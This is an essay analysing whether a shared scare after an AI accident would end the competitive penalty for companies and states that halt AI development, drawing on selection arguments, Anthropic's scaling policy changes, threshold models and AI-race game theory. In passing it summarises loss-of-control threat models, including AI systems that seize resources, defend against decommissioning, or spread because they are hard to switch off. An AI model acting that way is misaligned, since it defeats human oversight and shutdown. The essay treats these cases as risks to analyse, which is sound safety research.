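# Whether shared alarm after a visible AI failure would end the competitive penalty for stopping

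## The argument that competition removes actors willing to stop

Several companies, and the states behind them, are building AI systems that can do a growing share of human work. Some researchers fear that people could lose control of these systems. A common reply is that people would then switch them off or stop building new ones. One argument against that reply is that companies and states that stop lose business or power to those that carry on, so competition leaves the market, or the military lead, to those that do not stop. The objection to this argument is that a frightening accident could make all of them willing to stop at once, and no one gains an advantage if everyone stops.

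A few terms help. Call a company or state that develops or runs advanced AI, and can decide to stop, an actor. Its willingness to stop is its readiness to halt when it judges the danger high enough. The argument then has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Actors differ in willingness to stop. Given the same evidence of danger, some would halt and others would carry on.
2. Halting costs an actor revenue, technical position or (for a state above all) security.
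3. What the halting actor loses goes, at least in part, to actors that carry on.
4. The difference in willingness persists. An actor that carried on through one scare would tend to carry on through the next.
5. So, over a run of scares, actors that do not stop come to hold more and more of the market or of power, and few that would halt remain.

This process selects against actors willing to stop. As with natural selection, nobody has to plan it, and no actor has to change its mind. The cautious companies do not have to go bankrupt either, because if they shrink to a twentieth of the market, their decision to stop no longer protects many people.

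Premise 2 has to mean a net cost, since a company that halts before its product hurts someone may do better than one that does not. A net cost would by itself shrink the halting actor's share. Premise 3 adds a reward for carrying on, which also gives a wavering actor a reason not to halt. Without premise 4, a company that halts this year might carry on next year, the losses would fall on everyone in turn, and no type of actor would build up over time.

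### Where the argument comes from

Most of this argument comes from three well-known pieces of AI safety writing, though none of them relies on companies or states having a fixed willingness to stop.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), describes two ways people could lose control without a sudden coup by one machine. In the first, institutions hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as profit or reported crime, and human judgement slowly loses influence. Christiano mentions competition between states in one sentence, where he writes that some may slow down but "will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". He thus states premise 2 and hints at premise 3, but he does not claim that the states that slow down dwindle until none are left.

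Christiano's second story does involve selection, but of AI systems rather than actors. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence would score well because good performance is a way to gain influence. He expects some of these systems to fail badly from time to time, such as an automated law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and defends itself against being decommissioned. He doubts that people will manage an expensive response before they get a clear "warning shot", the usual term in this literature for a frightening event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger. This leaves room for alarm to change what actors do, though he also worries that if people are good at fixing small failures, no medium-sized warning will ever come.

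In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch gives competition a larger role. He imagines companies that automate their management. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind, and the automated ones come to trade mostly with each other, in what he calls a production web. In one version of the story, governments demand regular reports from these companies. Some countries loosen their rules to attract them, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their own rules or fall behind. Some people ask officials to shut the web down, but governments see no way to do it short of civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, "so no shutdown occurs".

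Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. Shutting down one company or AI system changes little, because another takes over its part. This conclusion is close to that of the selection argument, but it requires only that someone be ready to fill each vacant place, not that cautious and incautious actors differ in a lasting way. Critch's strict countries can also survive by ceasing to be strict. The result would be the same as under selection, a world with no strict countries, but countries that had adapted by giving up strictness might also adapt by returning to it.

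One of Critch's own examples supports the objection. When a group is walking to a restaurant, it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of going than to persuade one person to leave the group. He suspects something similar is true of AI, and that changing the structure of a whole society might be easier than stopping one company. But in his stories, universal alarm comes too late. People come to see "with collective certainty" that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are too well defended, and too bound up with basic needs, for anyone to stop them.

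*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) matches the form of this argument most closely. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection in any population: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones (retention), and different variants must spread at different rates (differential fitness). Premise 1 above is variation, premises 2 and 3 together give differential fitness, and premise 4 is retention. The Price equation, an algebraic identity, expresses the same conditions.

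But Hendrycks is describing selection among AI systems. He argues that people are much more likely to deactivate a system that is easy to switch off than one embedded in daily operations, so the harder one to remove spreads. He also claims, more briefly, that rivals will outcompete companies and countries that resist handing decisions to AI, while those that go along will expand their influence. Halting is an extreme case of resisting delegation, but the two are not quite the same. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition and therefore the selection.

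Retention is easy to defend for AI systems because developers copy code, reuse designs and train new models on much the same data. But a company's willingness to stop depends on its managers, investors, legal structure and reading of the evidence, and any of these can change quickly. Extending Hendrycks's argument from AI systems to the actors that build them therefore requires a separate reason to believe premise 4.

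### Three kinds of halt

Halting can mean stopping training, withholding a release or shutting down a system already in use. Premise 2 is more plausible for some of these than for others, because an actor gives up something different in each case.

A developer that halts training can keep selling its existing products, so its revenue does not fall at once. But it falls behind as rivals release new models, and it still has to pay for staff and computers. The gap may grow if each generation of models helps build the next, because a developer without its next model may also work more slowly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It also reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly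 overstates the true gain in productivity.

A developer that withholds a finished model loses the revenue it would have earned, after already paying to train it. But the developer can still use the model for its own research, so its technical position may hardly suffer. Withholding the model also leaves in place the risks of merely possessing it, such as its theft or its escape during internal use. In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023) distinguished these risks from those of people using a model.

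Premise 3 fits shutdown best. Income from the system stops the same day. Customers who built their work around it lose it and have strong reason to move to a rival, perhaps for good. Much of the harm also falls on people outside the company, and it grows as they come to depend on the system. Christiano made this point on the podcast AXRP (2021), arguing that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they will eventually be unable to reverse the change. The AI workers could prevent a reversal, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI workers, would not want one.

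An actor might readily delay a release but still refuse to shut down a system that its customers use every day, so evidence about one kind of halt is only weak evidence about the others.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models. Changes to its written policy on stopping illustrate the argument fairly well, though not completely.

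In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its safety procedures. The pledge covered training and release, and did not require Anthropic to shut down existing uses of Claude. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The pledge did not depend on what competitors did, though people often describe it more loosely as unconditional. Anthropic later wrote that it had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

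Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all took care but no one can bring that about alone. If one developer paused while others pressed ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic is itself making most of the selection argument here. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had put it more bluntly to TIME, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

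Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations involving what the policy calls highly capable models (roughly, models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams). In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and it will delay until it can too. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some rival is careless, which is the situation the selection argument describes. Anthropic may still choose to halt in that situation. If it goes ahead largely on the ground that rivals pose the same risks anyway, its board and a separate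 trust must approve, and it must explain in a public report how the comparison with competitors affected its decision. Anthropic had amended the policy four more times by July 8, 2026, and the version of that date still lists the appendix on competitors.

This is limited evidence for the argument, because no one had paused and then lost the market. Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast. Its announcement of version 3.0 also gave other reasons, including a political climate hostile to regulation, safeguards at the higher levels that no company could easily achieve alone, and tests that gave ambiguous results (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels of capability, the world "would clearly see the dangers" and governments would coordinate. Instead, its tests often could not settle whether a model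 had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for convincing others. An accident might persuade people where the tests did not.

In its June 2026 paper on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (quoted in Scientific American). It wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to "agree to stop under the same conditions" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), so a pause by one laboratory alone would not qualify. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control.

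Anthropic's offer can also be read less charitably. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before it called for the pause. An offer to halt if everyone else does commits a company to nothing until everyone else accepts. A company that was sincerely afraid and believed premises 2 and 3 would probably make the same offer, so the offer is not evidence of how willing Anthropic is to stop.

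### The premise in dispute

Anthropic's change of policy is a problem for premise 4. In 29 months, Anthropic replaced a pledge that didn't depend on its rivals' behavior with one that does, so its stated willingness to stop was clearly not fixed, and it changed in the direction competition would push it. But if expectations about rivals can make a company less willing to stop, fear might make it more willing, and under the new policy Anthropic is most ready to delay when its rivals are careful too.

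The objection supposes that an accident causes shared alarm, meaning that it raises the perceived danger for all the relevant actors at about the same time, and that the alarm is strong enough to make each of them halt. Premise 1 is then false in the way that matters for as long as the alarm lasts. Each actor still loses something by halting, but no other actor is left to take the business or the lead it gives up.

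A defender of the argument can accept that an accident might make every actor more willing to halt, because the least worried actor could still be unwilling to do so. This holdout would gain more than in an ordinary year, because all its competitors would have halted at the same time. Premise 4 therefore requires only that the accident not close the gap between actors that would halt and those that would not.

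## Willingness to stop as a response to danger

The objection can be put in terms of a danger threshold, the level of perceived danger above which an actor stops. An actor's threshold might stay the same for years while its behavior changes because it perceives a different level of danger.

An accident changes perceived danger in two ways. Part of the change is common to everyone, since all actors learn the same alarming fact. The rest is peculiar to each actor, which may think the accident says more or less about its own systems. If an actor perceived danger d before the accident, it halts afterwards when

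d + s + e > T

where s is the common shock, e is the actor's own reading of the accident (positive or negative) and T is its threshold. Call T − d the actor's margin, the amount by which its fear would have to rise before it halted. Everyone halts if s + e is larger than the margin for every actor.

The common shock raises every actor's fear by the same amount, so their margins still differ, as premise 4 requires. But selection depends on what actors do, and if the shock exceeds even the largest margin, they all behave the same way.

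Suppose four companies share a market and interpret an accident in the same way, so e is zero for each. On an arbitrary scale of fear, company A has a margin of 1 and 20% of the market, B has a margin of 3 and 40%, C has a margin of 5 and 30%, and D has a margin of 9 and 10%. A shock of 2 stops only A, a shock of 6 stops everyone except D, and a shock of 10 stops all four. But if D thinks the accident is less relevant to its own systems, so its e is −2, it continues even after a shock of 10.

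Grace (2022) makes much the same point in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, using the example of eating sand. People everywhere avoid it without a treaty because almost nobody would gain by doing it. She argues that if advanced AI is bad for whoever builds it, good information might be enough to make everyone hold back, though one would still have to deal with irrational people and people with unusual values. Company D represents these people here.

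### What a halt does to market share

Let x be the combined market share of the companies that halt, and let k be the fraction of its business that each of them loses. Together they keep x(1 − k). The others keep 1 − x, so the whole market shrinks to 1 − kx, and the new share of the companies that halted is

x(1 − k) / (1 − kx).

The table applies this to the four companies with k = 0.3, which is an illustrative value, not an estimate of the competitive penalty for a real halt.

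| Shock | Who halts | Their share before | Their share after | A's share after (20% before) | D's share after (10% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 20% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 10.6% |
| 4 | A and B | 60% | 51.2% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| 6 | A, B and C | 90% | 86.3% | 19.2% | 13.7% |
| 10 | All four | 100% | 100% | 20% | 10% |

As alarm spreads, A loses less by halting because more of its rivals shrink too. But D gains more until it also halts.

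Partial alarm can therefore make selection stronger. With k = 0.3, the companies that halt lose 5.1 percentage points of the market if they start with 20% of it, and 8.8 points if they start with 60%. The loss peaks at 8.9 points when they hold about 54%, then stays above 5.1 points until they hold about 85%. An accident that raised the halting companies' share from 20% to 80% would therefore move more business to the holdouts.

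Economists and biologists use a close relative of this formula, the replicator equation, to describe how competing types spread. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), for example, applies it to two kinds of trader. The share x of one kind changes at a rate of x(1 − x) times the difference in performance between the two. This rate is zero when x is 0 or 1, since there is then only one kind of trader. But the state in which every company halts is fragile. With k = 0.3, a very small company that resumed while all the others stayed halted would increase its market share by about 43%.

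The share formula also assumes, generously, that the lost business disappears. Under Premise 3 of the selection argument, at least some of it goes to rivals. If all of it did, D would have 37% of the market after A, B and C halted, instead of 13.7%. Each halting company would lose 30% of its share however many others halted with it, so wider alarm would not reduce that loss until D halted too. If the same companies halted in every scare and won nothing back in between, D would hold more than half the market after two scares, compared with seven if the lost business disappeared.

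The actual outcome would probably fall between these cases. To reach 37%, D would have to serve nearly four times as many customers, and it might not have the computers or staff. Some customers would rather wait for their old supplier to resume. If customers were frightened enough to leave D as well, D might gain nothing by carrying on.

### Selection and changes of mind

The Price equation, which Hendrycks used to set out the conditions for natural selection, helps show where the two sides disagree. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) explains it as the sum of two parts. The first is selection, which changes the average of a trait because units with more of it grow faster or slower than the rest. The second covers changes within each unit, such as a difference between a parent and its offspring.

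Here the units are companies, and the trait is willingness to stop, averaged across the market with larger companies counting for more. The average can fall because willing companies lose business, or because individual companies become less willing. The selection argument uses the first part and, through premise 4, sets the second to zero. Biologists often do the same. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, notes that applications often use only the selection part, and that critics attack them for dropping the other. Dropping it is especially risky when the units are companies, because they can change without being replaced. *Population Thinking, Price’s Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* (2004) divides change within an industry into the same two parts, a selection effect and an "innovation effect".

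In the example, A and B halt after a shock of 4, and the share of the market held by companies that would halt at that level of danger falls from 60% to 51.2%. If companies with 18% of the holdouts' business then change their minds for good, the willing share returns to 60%. In general the fraction needed is kx, so it would be 27% if companies with 90% of the market had halted. A moderate number of lasting conversions can therefore cancel the effect of selection.

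The second part can also be negative, as it was when Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. A company might similarly learn from an accident that it can survive a scare without stopping.

Finding out which part is larger takes evidence about real companies because the equation, as Gardner stresses, is true by definition and makes no prediction. It does help separate two versions of the objection. In the weaker version, fear makes every company stop for a while. Growth then no longer depends on willingness to stop, so the selection part is zero, but the companies' thresholds still differ, and those differences matter again once the fear fades. In the stronger version, the accident permanently lowers the thresholds, and only this could undo the effects of earlier scares.

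### When actors watch each other

So far each company has considered only the danger. The sociologist Max Weber described people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain, without taking any notice of each other. In the simplest form of the objection, companies respond to an AI accident in the same way.

Companies do watch their rivals, though. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Granovetter (1978), models situations in which each person's choice depends on how many others have already made it. Its main example is a riot. A person's threshold is the proportion of the crowd he would have to see rioting before he joined in, which is the point at which he thinks the advantages of joining outweigh the disadvantages. Here it is called a participation threshold, to distinguish it from the danger threshold.

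Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, one will riot if one other person has, one needs two others, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins him, then the third, until all 100 riot. But if someone who needs two others takes the place of the person who needed one, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The crowd is almost identical, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to one.

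If companies halt the way people join a riot, each acting once enough others have, the same accident might stop a whole industry or a single company, depending on how readily one company in the middle of the sequence halts. If only one company stopped, that would not show that nearly all the others were reckless, because most of them might have been ready to halt if a few more had done so first.

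A wider spread of opinion can sometimes help. In another of Granovetter's examples, the 100 thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the spread is small, the riot stops at about six people. Once the standard deviation passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, because enough people now have very low thresholds to set off the rest. The selection argument treats variation in willingness to stop as what selection acts on, but that variation also supplies the first actors to stop.

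Companies are also more likely to all halt when there are few of them. If each of two companies is equally likely to halt unprompted or to need the other to halt first, both halt in three cases out of four. With five companies, each equally likely to need zero, one, two, three or four others to halt first, all five halt about 41% of the time. With 100 companies, each equally likely to need any number from zero to 99, the figure is below 3%. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so one or two early halts could matter a great deal. These figures assume that the number each company needs is independent of the others' and that everyone can see who has halted.

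Granovetter discusses cases in which people hide their decisions because they fear being in the minority. Enough people may have acted to persuade the rest, but the rest often can't see it. A developer that quietly stops a training run to avoid worrying its investors will not persuade anyone else to stop.

Even shared fear may not make developers stop if it is private. Suppose two developers would each halt if they expected the other to, and each discovers the same dangerous flaw in its own models. Neither knows that the other has found it, so neither halts. Now suppose the first learns of the second's discovery, but the second still thinks the first is unaware. The second expects the first to carry on, so it carries on too. The first can work this out, so it also carries on, even though it knows that both are alarmed.

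They lack common knowledge, the state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a dramatic incident can coordinate a mob as a leader would, since everyone sees it and can expect the others to act on it. The political scientist Michael Chwe later wrote about the role of public information in this kind of coordination. A public accident is therefore more useful for coordination than a confidential warning, even if the warning contains better evidence. But the accident makes only the danger common knowledge, not whether the others have stopped. Customers notice within minutes if a product goes offline, while a halt in training is hard for outsiders to confirm.

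Granovetter's simple model assumes that people who join once enough others have joined will not leave as the number grows. But he mentions people who might join a riot at 50% participation and leave at 90%, for fear of reprisals. An AI company could behave similarly for a different reason. If no one else halts, D keeps 10% of the market by carrying on and falls to 7.2% by halting, a difference of 2.8 points. If A, B and C have all halted, the difference is 3.7 points. When the others halt, D is less likely to fall behind by joining them, but carrying on also becomes more profitable. A company would therefore be more inclined to join if it mainly fears being left behind, and less inclined if it mainly wants to overtake its rivals.

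### What the objection requires

A shared alarm can stop selection completely only if it reaches every relevant actor, makes them halt at about the same time and to the same extent, and lasts long enough. Each requirement follows from the share formula.

The alarm has to reach every actor that could take business or power from those that halt. This may be a small group, since a company with no competing product gains little by carrying on. Grace guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would slow development considerably, though she says she has little evidence for this. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she quotes, argues that if the leading laboratories all held back, weaker ones would reach the same capabilities within a few years, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. Grace replies that even a short delay could be valuable, and that the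 world may not be full of groups determined to press on. But if Yudkowsky is right that weaker laboratories would catch up, a longer halt has to include more actors.

Timing matters because losses build up during a halt. If D joins only after each of the others has lost 15% of its business, D's share of the market will have risen from 10% to 11.6%. D keeps that gain even if it then halts as firmly as the rest.

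Equal depth means that each actor loses about the same fraction of its business in a halt. Suppose two groups split a market equally, and the first shuts down products and loses 30% of its business while the second only delays a release and loses 5%. Both have halted in some sense, but the first group's share falls from 50% to 42.4%. Even identical halts can cause unequal losses, since a company that sells only AI loses a larger fraction of its business than one for which AI is a sideline. Unequal losses select against willingness to stop only if the more willing actors tend to lose more, which seems likely when the most frightened companies also stop the most.

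Duration may be the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose a shock of 10 stops all four companies, and everyone's fear then fades by one point a month. D resumes after one month, C after five, B after seven and A after nine, so D operates alone for four months. Because the least cautious company stops last and resumes first, a slowly fading alarm becomes a partial one, with the effects in the table. The companies can avoid this if they remove the danger within the first month, or if something other than fear, such as a law, keeps D from resuming after that.

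A near miss may do little harm if D is small and cannot expand quickly. But even if a shared scare makes most of the industry halt, that is not enough to remove the penalty for stopping.

### An actor that depends on the system

The objection is harder to sustain when an actor is thoroughly alarmed by a system but would lose too much by switching it off. For example, a state might run its electricity grid with AI and believe there is a 2% chance each year of a disaster that would cost 100 units. The expected cost of leaving the system on is then 2 units a year, while running the grid without it would cost 5. If an accident elsewhere doubled the state's estimate of the risk to 4%, the state would still leave the system on, because switching it off would be worthwhile only above 5%. If the state later closed its manual control rooms, and running the grid without the system came to cost 10 units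 a year, that threshold would rise to 10%.

A state's fear may not match its willingness to halt, because its threshold depends on what it stands to lose as well as what it believes. Granovetter makes a similar point about delinquent boys interviewed by another sociologist. Most of them did not think it right to steal cars, but they joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. He also stresses that thresholds are specific to a situation, so a state may have a lower threshold for halting training than for shutting down its grid.

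Shared alarm does not solve this problem, because a shared halt removes only the harm that comes from competition. When all four companies in the example halt, their market shares stay the same, but each still loses 30% of its business. The state with the grid would still face a shortage of electricity if every other country shut down its own system on the same day, and the shortage might be worse because its neighbors would have less electricity to sell.

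If an actor that depends on AI does not compete with those that halt, its refusal to halt does not put them at a disadvantage. But suppose two competing banks use AI to process payments, and only one has kept enough staff to work without it. After an accident alarms both equally, the bank with the staff shuts its system down and loses customers to the bank that cannot. Selection then favors dependence on AI despite the shared alarm.

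A backup lowers the cost of stopping. If the state could run its grid without AI for 1 unit a year instead of 5, its original estimate of 2% would already justify a shutdown. But a backup costs money even in years without an accident, and a bank that pays for idle staff has to charge more than one that does not. Competition can therefore discourage backups and raise the cost of stopping before any accident happens. A later accident would then have to cause more alarm to bring about a stop.

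## Whether greater fear weakens the incentive to race

An actor's danger threshold depends partly on what it could gain by continuing, which might be enormous in a race to build advanced AI. An actor could be terrified of a catastrophe and still race because it expects a rival to build the same dangerous system anyway. Two recent models of the race differ on whether more fear would change this. In one, enough fear makes it possible for everyone to hold back, while in the other, the size of the feared catastrophe makes no difference.

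### Two kinds of game

Suppose two countries are developing AI, and each can be careful or race. In the table, the first number in each cell is what country 1 gets and the second is what country 2 gets.

| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1 races | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If country 2 is careful, country 1 gets 70 by racing and 60 by being careful. If country 2 races, country 1 gets 50 by racing and 30 by being careful. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both were careful. Promises don't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

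Now suppose racing is more dangerous than that, and take another 20 from both countries in every cell where anyone races.

| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| Country 1 races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

If both countries are careful, neither can now gain by racing alone. But if one races, the other still does better by racing too, because it gets 30 instead of 10. So there are two stable outcomes, both careful or both racing, and both countries prefer the first. This is a coordination game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

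### The RAND model

Both tables follow from a model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organization RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The model assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI first. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B.

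If both countries go at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse of AGI, loss of control over it and conflict between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone therefore raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if

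(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Mutual restraint is stable if the cost c is larger than the gain from accelerating alone. The tables use A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, which makes that gain 20. c is 10 in the first table and 30 in the second. All these values are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

In this model, the objection holds because enough fear of a shared catastrophe removes the reason to race against a careful rival. More fear beyond that point also helps, because it reduces how much the countries have to trust each other. If g is the gain from accelerating alone and c is the feared loss from a catastrophe, being careful is better than racing by c − g when the rival is careful, and worse by g when the rival races. Being careful is therefore the better bet when the chance that the rival is careful exceeds g/c. With g = 20, that chance must exceed two-thirds if c is 30, but only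 20% if c is 100.

More rivals would make this harder. If a country faced four, each able to take the same lead and do the same harm, and they decided independently, each would have to be about 90% likely to be careful for there to be a two-thirds chance that all four were.

The model also assumes much of what the objection has to prove, because both countries see the same risks and rewards and therefore share any alarm. Abraham and colleagues write that even countries with an incentive to cooperate would need ways to establish common knowledge of the danger and to verify each other's conduct. A careful country in this model still tries to build AGI, with more attention to risk, instead of halting, and AGI arrives in any case.

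A second version of the model comes closer to the costs of a real halt. It runs over many rounds, and in each round there is some chance that AGI does not yet arrive. In the meantime the countries earn a return on the AI they already have. If accelerating alone brings in more of this income, mutual restraint is stable only when the extra income per round is less than

(c − g)(1 − p)/p,

where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. With c = 30 and g = 20, the limit is 10 when p is 50% and only about 1.1 when p is 90%. A catastrophe that seems far away is a weak deterrent, because the income comes every round and the catastrophe can come only once.

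Repetition can also help, because a country can punish a rival that races, provided it can detect the racing. Suppose both start carefully, and each will race for good as soon as the other does. If income in the meantime is the same at either speed, restraint can last whenever c is greater than g(1 − p). With g = 20 and p = 90%, c only has to exceed 2, so even the first table's c of 10 would be enough.

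An accident might lower g as well as raise c. Abraham and colleagues note that racing could cause minor accidents, and that the public backlash could stall development and shrink the first mover's advantage.

### Tan's model

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about how much the size of a catastrophe matters. In this model too, two players are racing to AGI. The one that deploys it first is the leader and the other is the follower. The quantities are:

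- V, the value of AGI if it is safe
- π, the probability that it is safe
- S, the follower's share of the value
- I, the leader's cost of investment
- D, the cost of a catastrophe to each player

The leader's expected payoff is

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because a catastrophe would hit the follower just as hard. A player deploys when leading is worth more than following. Setting L equal to F removes the catastrophe term and leaves the value at which a player will deploy:

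V = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

With I = 10, S = 0 and π = 0.8, a player deploys if AGI is worth more than 12.5, whether D is 100, 200 or a million.

D does affect whether deploying is worth it compared with getting nothing. The leader breaks even when L = 0, which gives

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

| Cost of catastrophe D | Deploys above V = | Breaks even at V = | Leader's payoff at V = 30 | Follower's payoff at V = 30 |
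|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | −6 | −20 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | −26 | −40 |

At V = 30 and D = 100, the leader expects to lose 6 by going first and 20 by letting its rival go first. If D rises to 200, the expected losses are 26 and 40, so leading is still better by 14. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan concludes that greater danger widens this region without slowing anyone down.

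The paper gives the width of the region as the deployment threshold minus the break-even value, which is the wrong order, and claims that this difference grows with D. In the example, the difference falls from −25 to −50 as D rises from 100 to 200. Subtracting the threshold from the break-even value gives widths of 25 and 50, so the conclusion that the region widens still holds. The proof that the region exists also includes a condition on D that does not follow from the line before it. When the follower gets nothing, the region exists whenever D is above zero and safety is less than certain.

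Tan applies the result to warning shots. An accident may convince both players that D is larger than they thought, but D has no effect on when they deploy. A warning shot would work only if it led to rules that changed the payoffs, such as making the leader liable for unsafe deployment or giving the follower a share of the prize.

### Why the models disagree

The cost of catastrophe, c, cancels in the RAND model too, but only when the rival is racing. In that case, shown in the right-hand column of either table, country 1 bears c whatever it does, so racing is better by 20 however large c is. In the left-hand column, neither country bears c unless country 1 races.

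Tan's players are always in the right-hand column, because the only alternative to leading is following. Tan draws the same contrast: the RAND model describes a choice made before the race, while in his own model the race is under way and the rival accelerates by default. His comparison with a nuclear standoff shows how much this assumption matters. In the standoff, a country that does not strike survives, so waiting is worth about zero. The threshold for striking first then rises with D, and its formula matches the break-even formula for the AI race when S = 0.

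Suppose we add the missing outcome to Tan's example, in which nobody deploys and each player gets 0. If both try to deploy, assume that each has an even chance of being first. With V = 30 and D = 100, the payoffs are:

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 waits | 0, 0 | −20, −6 |
| Player 1 deploys | −6, −20 | −13, −13 |

This is a coordination game. A player should deploy if it expects its rival to deploy, as Tan argues, but should wait if it expects its rival to wait. The whole suicide region is a coordination game once nobody deploying is a possible outcome, because leading there is better than following but worse than nobody deploying. So a joint halt would be stable in the same region that Tan says grows with the danger. At V = 40, for example, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma if D is 100 and in a coordination game if D is 200.

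Greater fear also reduces how much each side needs to trust its rival. When V is 30 and D is 100, waiting is the better choice if the rival is more than about 54% likely to wait. When D is 200, that threshold falls to about 21%.

The two models therefore share the same arithmetic but differ in what each player expects the other to do. If everyone halts after an accident and can see that the others have halted, the left-hand column applies, and a more frightening accident makes the halt more stable. If one rival will clearly carry on, the right-hand column applies, and fear of a larger catastrophe gives the others no reason to stay halted. Besides taking market share, a single holdout changes what is rational for actors that would otherwise have waited.

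Tan's paper also does not calculate the value of being able to wait, which he leaves to future research. His thresholds come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. Earlier research on technology races, which he cites, found that rivals may both delay when the technology is uncertain enough.

### How likely a catastrophe is

Tan's deployment threshold depends on π, the probability the players assign to AGI being safe, but not on D, the harm from a catastrophe, which both players share. If an accident halves π from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold doubles from 12.5 to 25. The leader's expected winnings fall because an unsafe system brings no prize.

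Alarm can therefore slow the race in Tan's own model if the accident changes beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is. Real accidents would often do this. If a system escaped its developer's control, people would learn something about whether the next one would stay under control, and perhaps less about how much damage the worst failure could do.

How much this helps depends on how much AGI is worth. If it were worth 20, the fall in π would stop both players from deploying, but if it were worth 100, they would carry on until they believed the chance of safety was below 10%. The value of AGI may also rise as the technology improves. If it doubled every year, halving π would delay deployment by only a year.

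The threshold also depends on S, the share of the value that the follower keeps. Tan sets S near zero, assuming that the first country or company to reach AGI would come to dominate every rival. If the follower kept 30% of the value, the threshold would be 31.25 instead of 12.5. If it kept half, leading would bring no advantage. Customers of today's AI companies can choose among several suppliers, so the assumption fits a contest for military dominance better than ordinary commercial competition.

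### Fear of a less careful rival

So far both players have been equally safe. If a player thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the advantage of leading becomes, with S = 0,

L − F = π(self)V − I + D(π(self) − π(rival)).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the safety the player thinks it gains by deploying before a careless rival, and it grows with D. Suppose the player puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 75%. If D is 100, it will deploy if AGI is worth more than 6.25 to it, compared with 12.5 if it thought both were equally safe. If D is 200, the threshold is zero, and the player would deploy AGI that was worth nothing to it just to keep its rival from going first.

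When developers believe they are safer than their rivals, fear speeds up the race, especially for those that worry most about catastrophe. Tan gives the example of Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a counter to flaws he saw in OpenAI's and Google's systems. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, but at least one of them must be wrong.

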